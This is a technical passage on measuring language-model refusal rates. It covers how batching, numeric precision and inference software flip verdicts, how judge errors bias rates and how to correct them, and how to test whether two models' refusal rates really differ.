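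Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the top two tokens' scores have to be for a change in batch size to alter which token ranks first. They ran a small Qwen model in float16, a more precise 16-bit format, over 32,640 token choices, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases (0.19%). In all 62, the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, which makes the leading token at most about 5% more probable than the runner-up. Only 4.3% of all the choices were that close.

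When they repeated the run with one sequence at a time, no token changed, so the arithmetic is repeatable as long as the batch shape stays the same. A hosted service usually fills its batches with whatever requests arrive together, which means an outside evaluator can't keep that shape fixed.

If each token in a 200-token response had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, 32% of responses would contain at least one change. On mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of a model's answers differed between a batch size of 1 and a batch size of 32. Refusal verdicts should be much more stable than the text, because the first few words usually show whether the model is refusing, and later changes rarely reverse the verdict.

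### Evidence from mathematics tests

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations that varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four), and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these configurations, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

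| Model | AIME'24, bfloat16 | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9.15 points on AIME'24 amount to fewer than three answers, because the benchmark has only 30 problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviations in bfloat16 were between 0.8 and 1.6 points.

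These results show that precision is the main cause, but they don't measure how much a refusal rate would change. One changed token in the middle of a calculation can make the final answer wrong, whereas a refusal is usually decided at the start of the response. A model that reasons at length before deciding whether to refuse may behave more like the DeepSeek models here. The main refusal studies mostly used responses of 512 tokens or fewer, which is too short to test this.

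Changing the software can affect answers more than changing the batch. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B 256 school mathematics problems under greedy decoding. Repeated runs with identical settings changed the text of only 0.86% of answers. Switching between two standard programs for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, changed 52% to 55%. The same switch changed 43% of answers for Mistral-7B and 39% for Llama-3.1-8B. Turning on prefix caching, which reuses calculations when several prompts begin with the same text, changed 30% to 52% of answers across three model families. An evaluator should therefore expect more changes when rerunning a benchmark after a software update than when rerunning it with the same software and settings.

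Results can also differ between inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its responses. Verma reports that *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared engines on identical weights and found that the jailbreak success rate varied by 8.9 points, about six times the 1.5-point standard error in the running example. Some of the differences came from the engines' default settings rather than from rounding, so an evaluator could correct them.

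### How many refusal verdicts flip

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can still tell harmful requests from benign ones when the text is disguised. The researchers took 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and 100 benign prompts on matching themes, and encoded them, for example by replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same. All models used greedy decoding with a batch size of 8. When the researchers repeated a condition, only 12% to 58% of responses were identical character for character, but just 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed.

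The paper's main measure is the harm gap, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. It is inconsistent about how far this gap moved, giving a maximum of 1 point in its reproduction notes but 1 to 6 points over four to eight repeats per model in its main text. The wider range is safer to use.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, combines four studies of how batching affects safety tests at temperature 0. The first covered three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and batch sizes from 1 to 32. Automatic scoring found that 0.51% of safety labels changed, compared with 0.14% of labels on tests of knowledge and reasoning. A reviewer read 63 of the responses with changed labels and judged that the model's behaviour had changed in 17. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the scoring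 rule had misread. Kadadekar's corrected rate is about 0.16%, though it rests on one person's judgement.

The second study extended the test to 15 models. The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0.00% to 2.39%, and safety labels no longer changed more often than the others. How often a model's labels changed had no detectable connection with the type of safety training it had received, but across models it had a correlation of 0.91 with how often the text changed. An evaluator can therefore compare the texts of two runs, without a judge, for an early indication of whether labels are likely to change.

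*The Instability of Safety*, which ran each prompt five times at temperature 0, reports higher figures. Across those runs, between 4.9% (Gemma 3 12B) and 12.0% (Qwen 3 8B) of its 876 prompts received more than one of three labels. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text in all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, compared with 17.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The study used default software settings and did not try to enforce repeatability, and some of the label changes occurred because the judge labelled identical text differently.

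| Source | What differed between runs | What counts as a flip | Share that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Repeat of the same condition | Refusal or not, between runs | 1.0–4.3% |
| Kadadekar, 3 models | Mainly batch size | Automatic safety label | 0.51% |
| Kadadekar, 3 models, after review | Mainly batch size | Real change in behaviour | About 0.16% |
| Kadadekar, 15 models | Mainly batch size | Automatic safety label | 0.00–2.39% |
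| *The Instability of Safety* | Five runs with different seeds | Any difference among three labels | 4.9–12.0% |

The table does not show that one set of models is 30 times less stable than another, because five runs with three labels produce more flips than two runs with two labels, even when the models are equally stable. Kadadekar's safety tests also include questions about social bias. Encoded prompts may be closer to the border between refusal and compliance than plain ones.

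Converting the five-run flip rates to disagreement between two runs removes one of these differences. Five runs make ten pairs. A prompt whose labels split four to one differs in four of those pairs, and one whose labels split three to two differs in six. *The Instability of Safety* also gives the average share of runs that match each prompt's most common label, which is 96.7% to 98.6% at temperature 0. Combined with the flip rates, these figures imply that two runs would disagree on about 2.4% of prompts for Gemma, 2.5% for Llama, 4.6% for Qwen 2.5 and 5.7% for Qwen 3. That is close to the range Zhang and colleagues found, even with three labels instead of two.

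### From flips to movement of the rate

Suppose an evaluator runs the same n prompts twice. Score a prompt +1 if its verdict changes to refusal, −1 if it changes away from refusal, and 0 if it stays the same. Let f be the share of verdicts that flip. If both directions are equally likely, the average score is zero and the variance of each score is f, because the squared score is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise. If prompts also flip independently, the sum of the n scores has a variance of nf. The change in the refusal rate is this sum divided by n, so

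standard deviation of the change = √(nf)/n = √(f/n).

With 400 prompts and f = 2%, the expected number of flips is eight. The number of flips to refusal and the number away from it will typically differ by √8, or about 2.8 prompts, which changes the refusal rate by 0.7 percentage points. The next table gives the typical change between two runs, in percentage points, and the standard error from sampling new prompts at a refusal rate of 90%.

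| Prompts | f = 0.16% | f = 0.5% | f = 1% | f = 2% | f = 4% | Standard error for new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Zhang and colleagues' data allow a rough check of the formula. For nine combinations of training stage and encoding, they report how much the refusal rate on the 100 harmful prompts changed when the evaluation was repeated. It did not change in five cases, changed by one percentage point in two, and changed by two points in the other two. The root mean square of these changes is 1.05 points, near the low end of the 1.0 to 2.1 points that the formula gives for flip rates of 1.0% to 4.3%.

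The changes in the harm gap are also consistent with random flips. The gap combines two refusal rates, so it varies more than either. If 4.3% of verdicts flip at random, the gap's highest and lowest values across eight runs should differ by about six points, which is the top of the published range. Zhang and colleagues remark that the flips "very nearly cancel", which chance is enough to explain.

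The difference between two runs includes the variation of both, so the standard deviation of one run is smaller, at √(f/2n). For 400 prompts and f = 2%, that is 0.5 points. When the evaluator has run the whole pool once, the standard error of the benchmark rate is this value rather than zero.

The 1.5-point standard error of the generalised rate already includes the variation from independent flips, as it does with sampled answers, so the evaluator should not add these 0.5 points to it. At a rate of 90%, the total variance of a single verdict is 0.09. At a flip rate of 2%, 0.01 of this is within prompts and 0.08 is between them, so averaging an unlimited number of reruns would reduce the standard error only from 1.5 to 1.4 points.

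### When flips favour one direction

In Kadadekar's study of 15 models, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. If both directions were equally likely, the first count should be about 120, with a standard deviation of 7.7, so 159 is five standard deviations too high. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the same prompt can flip at several batch sizes, but chance is still unlikely to explain a two-to-one ratio.

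At this ratio, flips toward refusal outnumber flips away from it by 78 out of 240, or about a third of all flips. If 2% of verdicts flip, the refusal rate rises by an average of 0.65 points. On 400 prompts, this is about as large as the random movement of 0.7 points. On 4,000 prompts, the random movement falls to 0.2 points but the average rise is still 0.65, so the formula is less adequate for larger benchmarks. If every flip went the same way, the rate would move by the full 2 points.

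The direction of the flips isn't consistent enough for a standard correction. In Kadadekar's study of batches that mix different kinds of prompt, 28 of 31 flips went toward the unsafe answer. The study found no overall effect of the mix, but it could reliably detect only effects of at least 4.7 points.

The two-to-one ratio comes from comparing different batch conditions, and a change of conditions can flip many prompts in the same direction. In a plain rerun, neither run differs systematically from the other, so flips in the two directions balance on average. The formula √(f/n) therefore suits repeats under the same conditions, provided that prompts flip independently. An evaluator who has changed the batch size, hardware or software should count the flips in each direction and report the net change.

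### Making the results repeatable

The most reliable general remedy is 32-bit arithmetic. On the same 32,640 token choices, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found 320 changes in bfloat16, 45 in float16 and none in 32-bit. They estimate that 32-bit arithmetic takes about twice the memory and computation. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which saves memory by storing the model's weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits for each calculation, but it still requires the slower arithmetic. Even 32-bit arithmetic does not guarantee identical results, since a small amount of variation remained on MATH500.

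Batch-invariant kernels, which are small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Kadadekar tested them on 55 cases in which a label had changed before. With the standard kernels of vLLM, a widely used inference engine, 22 labels flipped again, but no label or text changed with the batch-invariant kernels. The 22 in 55 is not a normal flip rate, because Kadadekar chose cases that had already flipped. The results are strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused the flips, but only for three small models on one type of GPU. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that batch-invariant kernels run at about half the normal speed.

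Other methods recompute only the tokens at risk of changing between runs. MarginGate, for example, rechecks a token when the two leading scores are close. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, it made whole responses repeatable on Llama-3.1-8B while rechecking 18.6% of tokens. They also tried training a model to leave wider gaps between the scores of its top two tokens. This reduced token flips by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Such training doesn't help an evaluator, because it changes the model being tested.

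The simplest precaution is to keep the whole setup the same between runs: GPU type and number, batch size, prompt order, numerical format, engine version, attention kernel and caching. Verma's 0.86% shows how well this can work. This method doesn't require slower arithmetic, but it requires control of the machine, and another laboratory may not have the same hardware.

A rerun that gives identical results does not prove that a setup is repeatable, because results may still vary at other sequence lengths. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching did not affect a Qwen model's scores when sequences were 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens and a batch size of 8, however, batching changed the gap between the top two scores at 53.5% of steps.

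Making an evaluation exactly repeatable can make it less realistic if the public service runs with standard kernels and large batches. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the batch settings and kernels that users will get, which seems right when the aim is to describe a deployed system.

### Whether hosted models still accept temperature 0

Evaluators can no longer request greedy decoding from some leading hosted models. In 2025, users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still set either the temperature or top_p, another sampling control, but not both, according to Anthropic's migration guide. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, returns an error for any temperature other than the default, according to the documentation for LiteLLM, a tool for calling models from many companies.

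OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports temperature and that OpenRouter ignores the setting. OpenRouter resells access to many models through one interface, so an evaluator might send the same temperature-0 request to ten models and get greedy answers from some and sampled answers from others, with no error message. These examples cover only Anthropic's models, and an evaluator should check the current documentation for every other model in a comparison.

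Rerunning a few prompts doesn't reliably show whether a service has ignored the setting, because most of Qwen 2.5's answers differed from run to run even under greedy decoding, as sampled answers do. The test is harder still with Fable 5.1, because a long chain of thought leaves more room for rounding to change the text, and users can't switch off the model's thinking, according to Anthropic's guide.

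If a model doesn't accept temperature 0, its refusal rate is a sampled rate, and the evaluator should describe it as one. Two complete runs still give a usable estimate of f, and √(f/n) applies whether rounding or sampling causes the flips, as long as the flips are independent across prompts.

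## How much uncertainty does the judge add?

The bootstrap resamples the judge's verdicts without checking whether they are correct. If the judge tends to mistake indirect refusals for compliance, every resample contains about the same share of those mistakes. They lower all the resampled refusal rates by a similar amount, so the spread of those rates doesn't measure this bias.

The standard error already includes random labelling mistakes, just as it includes independent flips, so the evaluator shouldn't add a separate term for them. But these mistakes also bias the rate. Suppose a model refuses 90% of prompts and the judge mislabels a random 3% of responses. Refusals mislabelled as non-refusals make up 2.7% of all responses, and the opposite mistake makes up 0.3%, because there are nine times as many refusals to mislabel. The judged rate therefore averages 87.6%. The 95% interval usually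 still contains 90% with 400 prompts, but almost never with 4,000.

### The same text judged twice

*The Instability of Safety* measured the judge's inconsistency on prompts where the model gave identical text in all five greedy runs. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. The paper therefore attributes at least 9 of Qwen's 81 greedy flips to the judge alone. If the judge were equally inconsistent on Qwen's other prompts, it would give mixed labels to about 51 of all 876, which could account for most of the flips.

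The judge ran at its default temperature of 1. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Greedy judging is therefore worth using where the provider allows it. Judging each response several times also reduces inconsistency, but not bias. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, nine of twelve judges were consistent enough to need only one reading per essay, yet each was too harsh or too lenient in its own way.

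Scoring mistakes distort flip counts much more than refusal rates. In Kadadekar's manual review, 73% of the candidate flips were scoring artefacts. Real flips were so rare that even occasional scoring mistakes could outnumber them. The reviewer read only responses whose labels had changed, so the review couldn't find real flips that the scoring rule had missed.

### Two judges on the same responses

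*The Instability of Safety* also compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, on 35,005 responses. Both judges used the same three labels and instructions, and they agreed on 89.1% of responses. Because both labeled most responses as refusals, they would have agreed 71.2% of the time even if each had assigned its labels at random in the same proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the observed agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (89.1 − 71.2)/(100 − 71.2) = 0.62.

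Disagreements between the judges change the refusal rate only if they don't balance, and neither figure shows whether they do. Here they didn't balance, since Llama alone labelled 2,520 responses as full refusals and Claude alone labelled 203. The table gives the refusal rates calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Partial compliance counted as non-refusal | Partial compliance counted as refusal |
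|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.0% | 94.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80.4% | 91.7% |

The refusal rate for the same responses ranges from 80% to 94%, depending on the judge and how partial answers are counted. Both matter more here than the choice of prompts, since the standard error for 876 prompts is about 1.3 points at a rate of 80%.

### What counts as a refusal

Some of this disagreement is about definitions. *CompOrca* (2026), which labels training data, counts a warning followed by a genuine attempt as compliance, and a referral to a professional as noncompliance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an on-topic answer without usable details as a refusal. That answer would probably be compliance under *CompOrca*'s rules, because the model tried to answer.

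Human annotators also often disagree about partial refusals. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), they agreed on only 48.57% of them. Statistical correction can't settle such cases because they have no agreed true label. The evaluator has to choose a rule for labeling them, and evaluations that use different rules measure different refusal rates.

The wording of a judge's instructions can change how many responses it labels harmful, even when the definition of harm is fixed. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' temperature-0 responses to 400 HarmBench prompts. One judge model then labelled them under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's stayed between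 3.2% and 5.2%. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or framing moved one model's rate by up to 20.1 points. Results for copyright requests varied most, by 39.6 points, while those for harassment requests did not vary. Zhang had no human labels and so can't say which version was most accurate.

Those are rates of harmful responses, and refusals may be easier to judge. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked two judges against human labels on 185 responses. Both judges agreed with the human labels more often about refusal than about unsafe compliance.

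### Correcting the refusal rate

Medical statisticians have the same problem with imperfect screening tests. Let q1, the sensitivity, be the share of true refusals that the judge labels as refusals. Let q0, the specificity, be the share of true non-refusals that it labels as non-refusals. "True" here means the label that careful human readers would give under the chosen rule. The judge's refusals consist of true refusals it recognises and non-refusals it mislabels, so

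observed rate = true rate × q1 + (1 − true rate) × (1 − q0).

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1).

If the judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.90, the corrected refusal rate is 0.80/0.87, or about 92%, compared with the observed 90%. About 368 of the 400 responses are then refusals, and the judge misses about 11 of them. It also labels about 3 of the roughly 32 non-refusals as refusals.

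This judge's two kinds of mistake cancel when the true refusal rate is 77%. The observed rate is too low when the true rate is above that and too high when it is below. If the model refused everything, the observed rate would average only 97%, so an observed 98% would give a corrected rate above 100%, which the evaluator has to cap at 100%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to language-model judges. They estimate q1 and q0 from a calibration set, which consists of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. With p for the observed rate, θ for the corrected rate, and m1 and m0 for the numbers of human-labelled refusals and non-refusals, the variance is approximately

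[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)².

With 100 human-labelled responses of each kind, the three terms in the numerator are 0.000225, 0.000006 and 0.000246. Dividing their sum by 0.87² gives 0.00063, so the standard error is 2.5 points instead of 1.5. Uncertainty about sensitivity contributes slightly more than the choice of prompts, and uncertainty about specificity contributes little because there are so few non-refusals. To compute intervals, Lee and colleagues add a few artificial observations to each estimate, as Agresti and Coull do for a simple rate. Here their method gives 87.2% to 98.0%, nearly twice the width of the uncorrected interval.

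In simulations with a judge whose sensitivity was 0.9 and specificity 0.7, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except near the few rates where the judge's errors cancel. Corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The next table compares how useful the human labels are with and without the judge, assuming a true refusal rate of 92%. In the corrected rows, the calibration responses are separate from the 400 test responses.

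| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected (about two points too low) | 1.5 points |
| Corrected, with q1 and q0 known exactly | 1.7 points |
| Corrected, 100 human-labelled responses of each kind | 2.5 points |
| Corrected, 200 human-labelled responses chosen at random | 2.3 points |
| Human labels only, 200 responses | 1.9 points |
| Human labels only, all 400 responses | 1.4 points |

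On benchmarks with fewer than roughly 800 prompts, 200 random human labels give a more precise refusal rate on their own than when they are used to correct this judge. On larger benchmarks, the corrected estimate is more precise. With a less accurate judge, it may never be, however large the benchmark. When Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, human labels alone gave lower variance than the corrected estimate for every judge, even assuming an unlimited test set.

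The correction can't make a perfect score reliable if the judge misses failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge of customer-transaction agents that detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If a refusal judge caught only a fifth of non-refusals (a specificity of 0.2), then 400 observed refusals in 400 responses would put the rate of failures it can detect below 0.75%, by the rule of three, but the rate of all failures only below 3.75%. If nobody has measured the specificity, a perfect score sets no upper limit on the rate of all failures.

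### Refusal judges compared with people

Several recent papers checked their refusal judges against human labels. The next table gives the judges' sensitivity and specificity, calculated from the published counts. The last column shows what an observed refusal rate of 90% would become after correction with these values. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, tested both a keyword list and a language model trained to recognise refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) used only responses on which two judges agreed.

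| Source and judge | Responses | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, trained model | 200 | 90.0% | 92.6% | 87.7% | 97% |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, keywords | 200 | 77.5% | 56.4% | 96.2% | Over 100% |
| Howard and colleagues, panel of three | 50 | 90.0% | 100% | 83.3% | 88% |
| *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, two judges | 89 | 91.0% | 98.3% | 75.9% | 89% |

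Three of the judges agree with people about 90% of the time, yet the corrected refusal rates range from 88% to 97%. Readers can therefore infer little about the size or direction of a judge's bias from its agreement rate alone. The keyword list missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly indirectly worded ones. Its errors were so heavily skewed toward missed refusals that an observed refusal rate of 90% would be practically impossible.

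The samples are too small for exact corrections, which also depend on how the researchers chose the responses. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* deliberately favoured difficult responses, so its judges probably do better on ordinary ones. In Howard and colleagues' sample, people confirmed 20 of the 25 responses that the panel classified as refusals and all 25 that it classified as non-refusals. If the researchers balanced the sample on purpose, the calculation behind the 88% is wrong, because refusals make up half the sample but 90% of the observed verdicts. Multiplying the observed rate by the confirmed share would instead give 0.9 × 20/25 = 72%. An evaluator can avoid this problem by labelling a random sample of responses or by reweighting a balanced one.

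The harmless response rate can have a larger bias. *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a safety method for models that take audio input, compared its judge's labels with human labels on 500 responses. The two agreed on 90.8% of responses, but the judge labeled 43 safe responses unsafe and only 3 unsafe responses safe. As a result, the harmless response rate was 54.8% by the judge's labels and 62.8% by the human labels. This eight-point gap is almost four standard errors for 500 prompts.

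Human labels are imperfect too. The two annotators in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* agreed with each other on 90.5% of responses, only slightly more often than the judge agreed with their consensus. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways models refuse, two coders judged whether the model had complied in each of 100 responses. They agreed on all 100, and the judge matched them on 95. When agreement is as low as 90.5%, the corrected rate depends noticeably on whose labels the evaluator treats as true.

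Judging errors can also cluster by prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that native speakers checked 320 of the judge's refusal labels in each of several Indian languages. Kappa was between 0.85 and 0.91 in every language except Telugu, where it was 0.56. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu. The evaluator should therefore treat the labels for one prompt as a group when estimating q1 and q0.

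### When calibration data comes from another model

Human labels are expensive, so an evaluator may want to calibrate the judge on one model's responses and reuse that calibration for other models. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the calibration and test sets have different true rates, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

A judge's error rates may change with the responses it grades. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the responses could raise a safety judge's false-negative rate by up to 0.24. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's responses did worse on other models' responses.

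Suppose models A and B both refuse 90% of prompts, but B refuses less directly, so the judge's sensitivity is 0.97 for A and 0.90 for B. With a specificity of 0.90 for both, the observed rates are 88.3% and 82.0%. Correcting both with A's figures gives 90.0% and 82.8%. The false gap grows from 6.3 to 7.2 points because the correction divides it by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A worse judge has a smaller J, so the correction enlarges the gap more.

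Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the labels with shared calibration put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. When each model was calibrated separately, the interval included the true difference but ran from −64 to +53 points.

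Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the difference between the two values could be zero, but passing this check isn't enough to justify shared calibration. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was compatible with zero, but shared calibration turned a true lead of 0.3 points into a clear deficit of 8.9 points.

The method that did best in Fiedler's tests, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them:

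estimate = human rate on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other responses − judge's rate on the labelled sample).

The method chooses the weight λ to minimise the variance. A poor judge gets a weight near zero, which leaves the estimate almost the same as from the human labels alone. PPI++ wasn't reliable everywhere. In biology it got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at about 14 points. It also needs human labels for each model, and Lee and colleagues show that methods of this kind become biased if the labelled sample has a different true rate from the rest. Labelling a random sample of the model's own benchmark responses avoids that bias. If people label a random 200 of the 400 responses in the running example and the judge labels the others, λ is about 0.36 and the standard error is 1.6 points, compared with 1.9 for the human labels alone.

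## How large must a difference between two models be?

On 400 prompts, a gap of about three points between two refusal rates near 90% can be statistically significant if the models give the same result on most prompts. If their results are unrelated, the gap has to exceed four points. An evaluator therefore needs to know both refusal rates and how many prompts the models differ on.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 400 prompts under greedy decoding, with these verdicts.

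| | B refuses | B does not refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 348 | 20 | 368 (92%) |
| A does not refuse | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Total | 356 (89%) | 44 | 400 |

A refuses exactly 12 more of these 400 prompts than B does. The statistical question is whether A would also refuse more prompts than B in the wider population.

### Why overlapping intervals don't settle it

The usual 95% intervals are 89.3% to 94.7% for A and 85.9% to 92.1% for B. They overlap, but that doesn't show that the gap is due to chance.

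Two intervals of this kind stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds the sum of their margins, here 5.7 points. That is too strict even if each model answers its own random set of 400 prompts, because both rates are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once. For separate sets, the standard error of the gap is

unpaired standard error = √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>²) = √(1.36² + 1.56²) = 2.1 points,

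so a gap of 4.1 points would be significant.

When both models answer the same prompts, much of the remaining uncertainty cancels too. If the benchmark happens to contain unusually many blatant requests, both refusal rates go up and the gap hardly changes. To take this into account, score each prompt +1 if only A refuses it, −1 if only B does, and 0 if the verdicts match. Let a be the share of prompts that only A refuses (5%) and b the share that only B refuses (2%). The average score is a − b, which is the gap of three points. The average squared score is a + b, so the variance of one score is a + b − (a − b)², and

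paired standard error = √([a + b − (a − b)²]/n) = √(0.0691/400) = 1.3 points.

The 95% interval for the gap is now 0.4 to 5.6 points, which excludes zero. The unpaired interval, −1.1 to 7.1 points, includes it.

An evaluator who has only the two standard errors and the correlation ρ between the models' verdicts can use an equivalent formula that Miller gives:

paired standard error = √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2ρ × SE<sub>A</sub> × SE<sub>B</sub>).

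In the example ρ is 0.60. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models and calls the gain in precision "free".

The correlation can also be negative. In RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues found rank correlations of −0.23 to −0.33 between DeepSeek R1 and the four Anthropic models. R1 refused few prompts, mostly harmless scripting tasks, while the Anthropic models mainly refused requests to design proteins. A negative correlation makes the paired standard error larger than the unpaired one, but the paired one is still correct. It can never exceed SE<sub>A</sub> + SE<sub>B</sub>, so two normal intervals that don't overlap still establish a difference.

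### The paired bootstrap

To bootstrap the gap between two models, the evaluator resamples prompts with replacement, keeping both models' verdicts on each prompt together. For each resample, the evaluator subtracts one model's refusal rate from the other's. The spread of these gaps gives the paired standard error and an interval, as with a single rate. Wang shows algebraically that the bootstrap variance equals the variance in the formula above.

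In the example, the gap is zero or reversed in only about 1% of redraws. Redrawing A's and B's verdicts separately would break the pairing and return the unpaired figure of 2.1 points. If the prompts come in related groups, the evaluator should redraw whole groups, keeping both models' verdicts on each prompt together.

### The exact McNemar test

McNemar's test uses only the discordant prompts, those on which the two models' verdicts differ. If the models have the same refusal rate in the population, A and B are equally likely to be the one that refuses a discordant prompt, so the 28 discordant prompts behave like 28 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of eight or fewer heads is 1.8%, and doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the opposite direction gives a p-value of 0.036.

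The next table gives the least lopsided split that is significant at the 5% level, and the gap it produces on 400 prompts.

| Discordant prompts | Least lopsided significant split | Gap on 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | None | – |
| 6 | 6–0 | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 9–1 | 2.0 points |
| 20 | 15–5 | 2.5 points |
| 28 | 20–8 | 3.0 points |
| 50 | 33–17 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 61–39 | 5.5 points |

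The more prompts the models disagree on, the larger the gap between their refusal counts must be to be significant. A gap of fewer than six prompts can never be significant in this test, so the four-prompt gap in the first section, between models that refused 360 and 364 of 400 prompts, could not have been significant regardless of which prompts each model refused.

The exact test is somewhat too strict. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated error rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a 5% significance level, the exact test's false-positive rate averaged only 2.0%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-positive rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. For the example, the mid-p value is 0.024. The choice matters in borderline cases,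 such as a 60–40 split of 100 discordant prompts, where the exact p-value is 0.057 and the mid-p value is 0.046.

A p-value doesn't show how large the gap is, so the evaluator also needs an interval. If 20 prompts are refused only by the first model and 8 only by the second, the p-value is 0.036 whether the benchmark has 400 prompts or 4,000, but the gap is 3 percentage points with 400 prompts and 0.3 with 4,000. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of how attaching an image changes a model's refusals, uses exact McNemar tests together with Newcombe's interval for paired differences. That interval adapts the Wilson method to pairs, so it suits rates near 0% or 100%.

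RefusalBench provides a real example, although with sampled answers. Weidener and colleagues compared three versions of Claude Opus on its 141 prompts, using the majority verdict of the five answers to each. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. The exact p-value for a 23–0 split is below one in a million. Related prompts can't explain this result, because the published breakdown implies that the 23 prompts come from 23 different bundles. Weidener and colleagues ran their own McNemar test on single answers, of which 112 changed one way and one the other. That test treats the five answers to a prompt as independent, so the majority verdicts are a safer basis, but both lead to the same conclusion.

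Opus 4.5 and 4.6 either both refused or both complied with each prompt. By the rule of three, they would probably disagree on fewer than about 2% of similar prompts, so their refusal rates on such prompts probably differ by less than about 2 percentage points.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

The power of a comparison is the chance that it will detect a real gap of a given size. Let d be the true gap and f the share of discordant prompts. The standard error is approximately √(f/n), because the (a − b)² term is usually tiny. The result is significant if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Observed gaps scatter around d, and 80% of them lie above d minus 0.84 standard errors. For 80% power, that point must be at the significance threshold, so

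d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(f/n), and therefore n = 7.85 × f/d².

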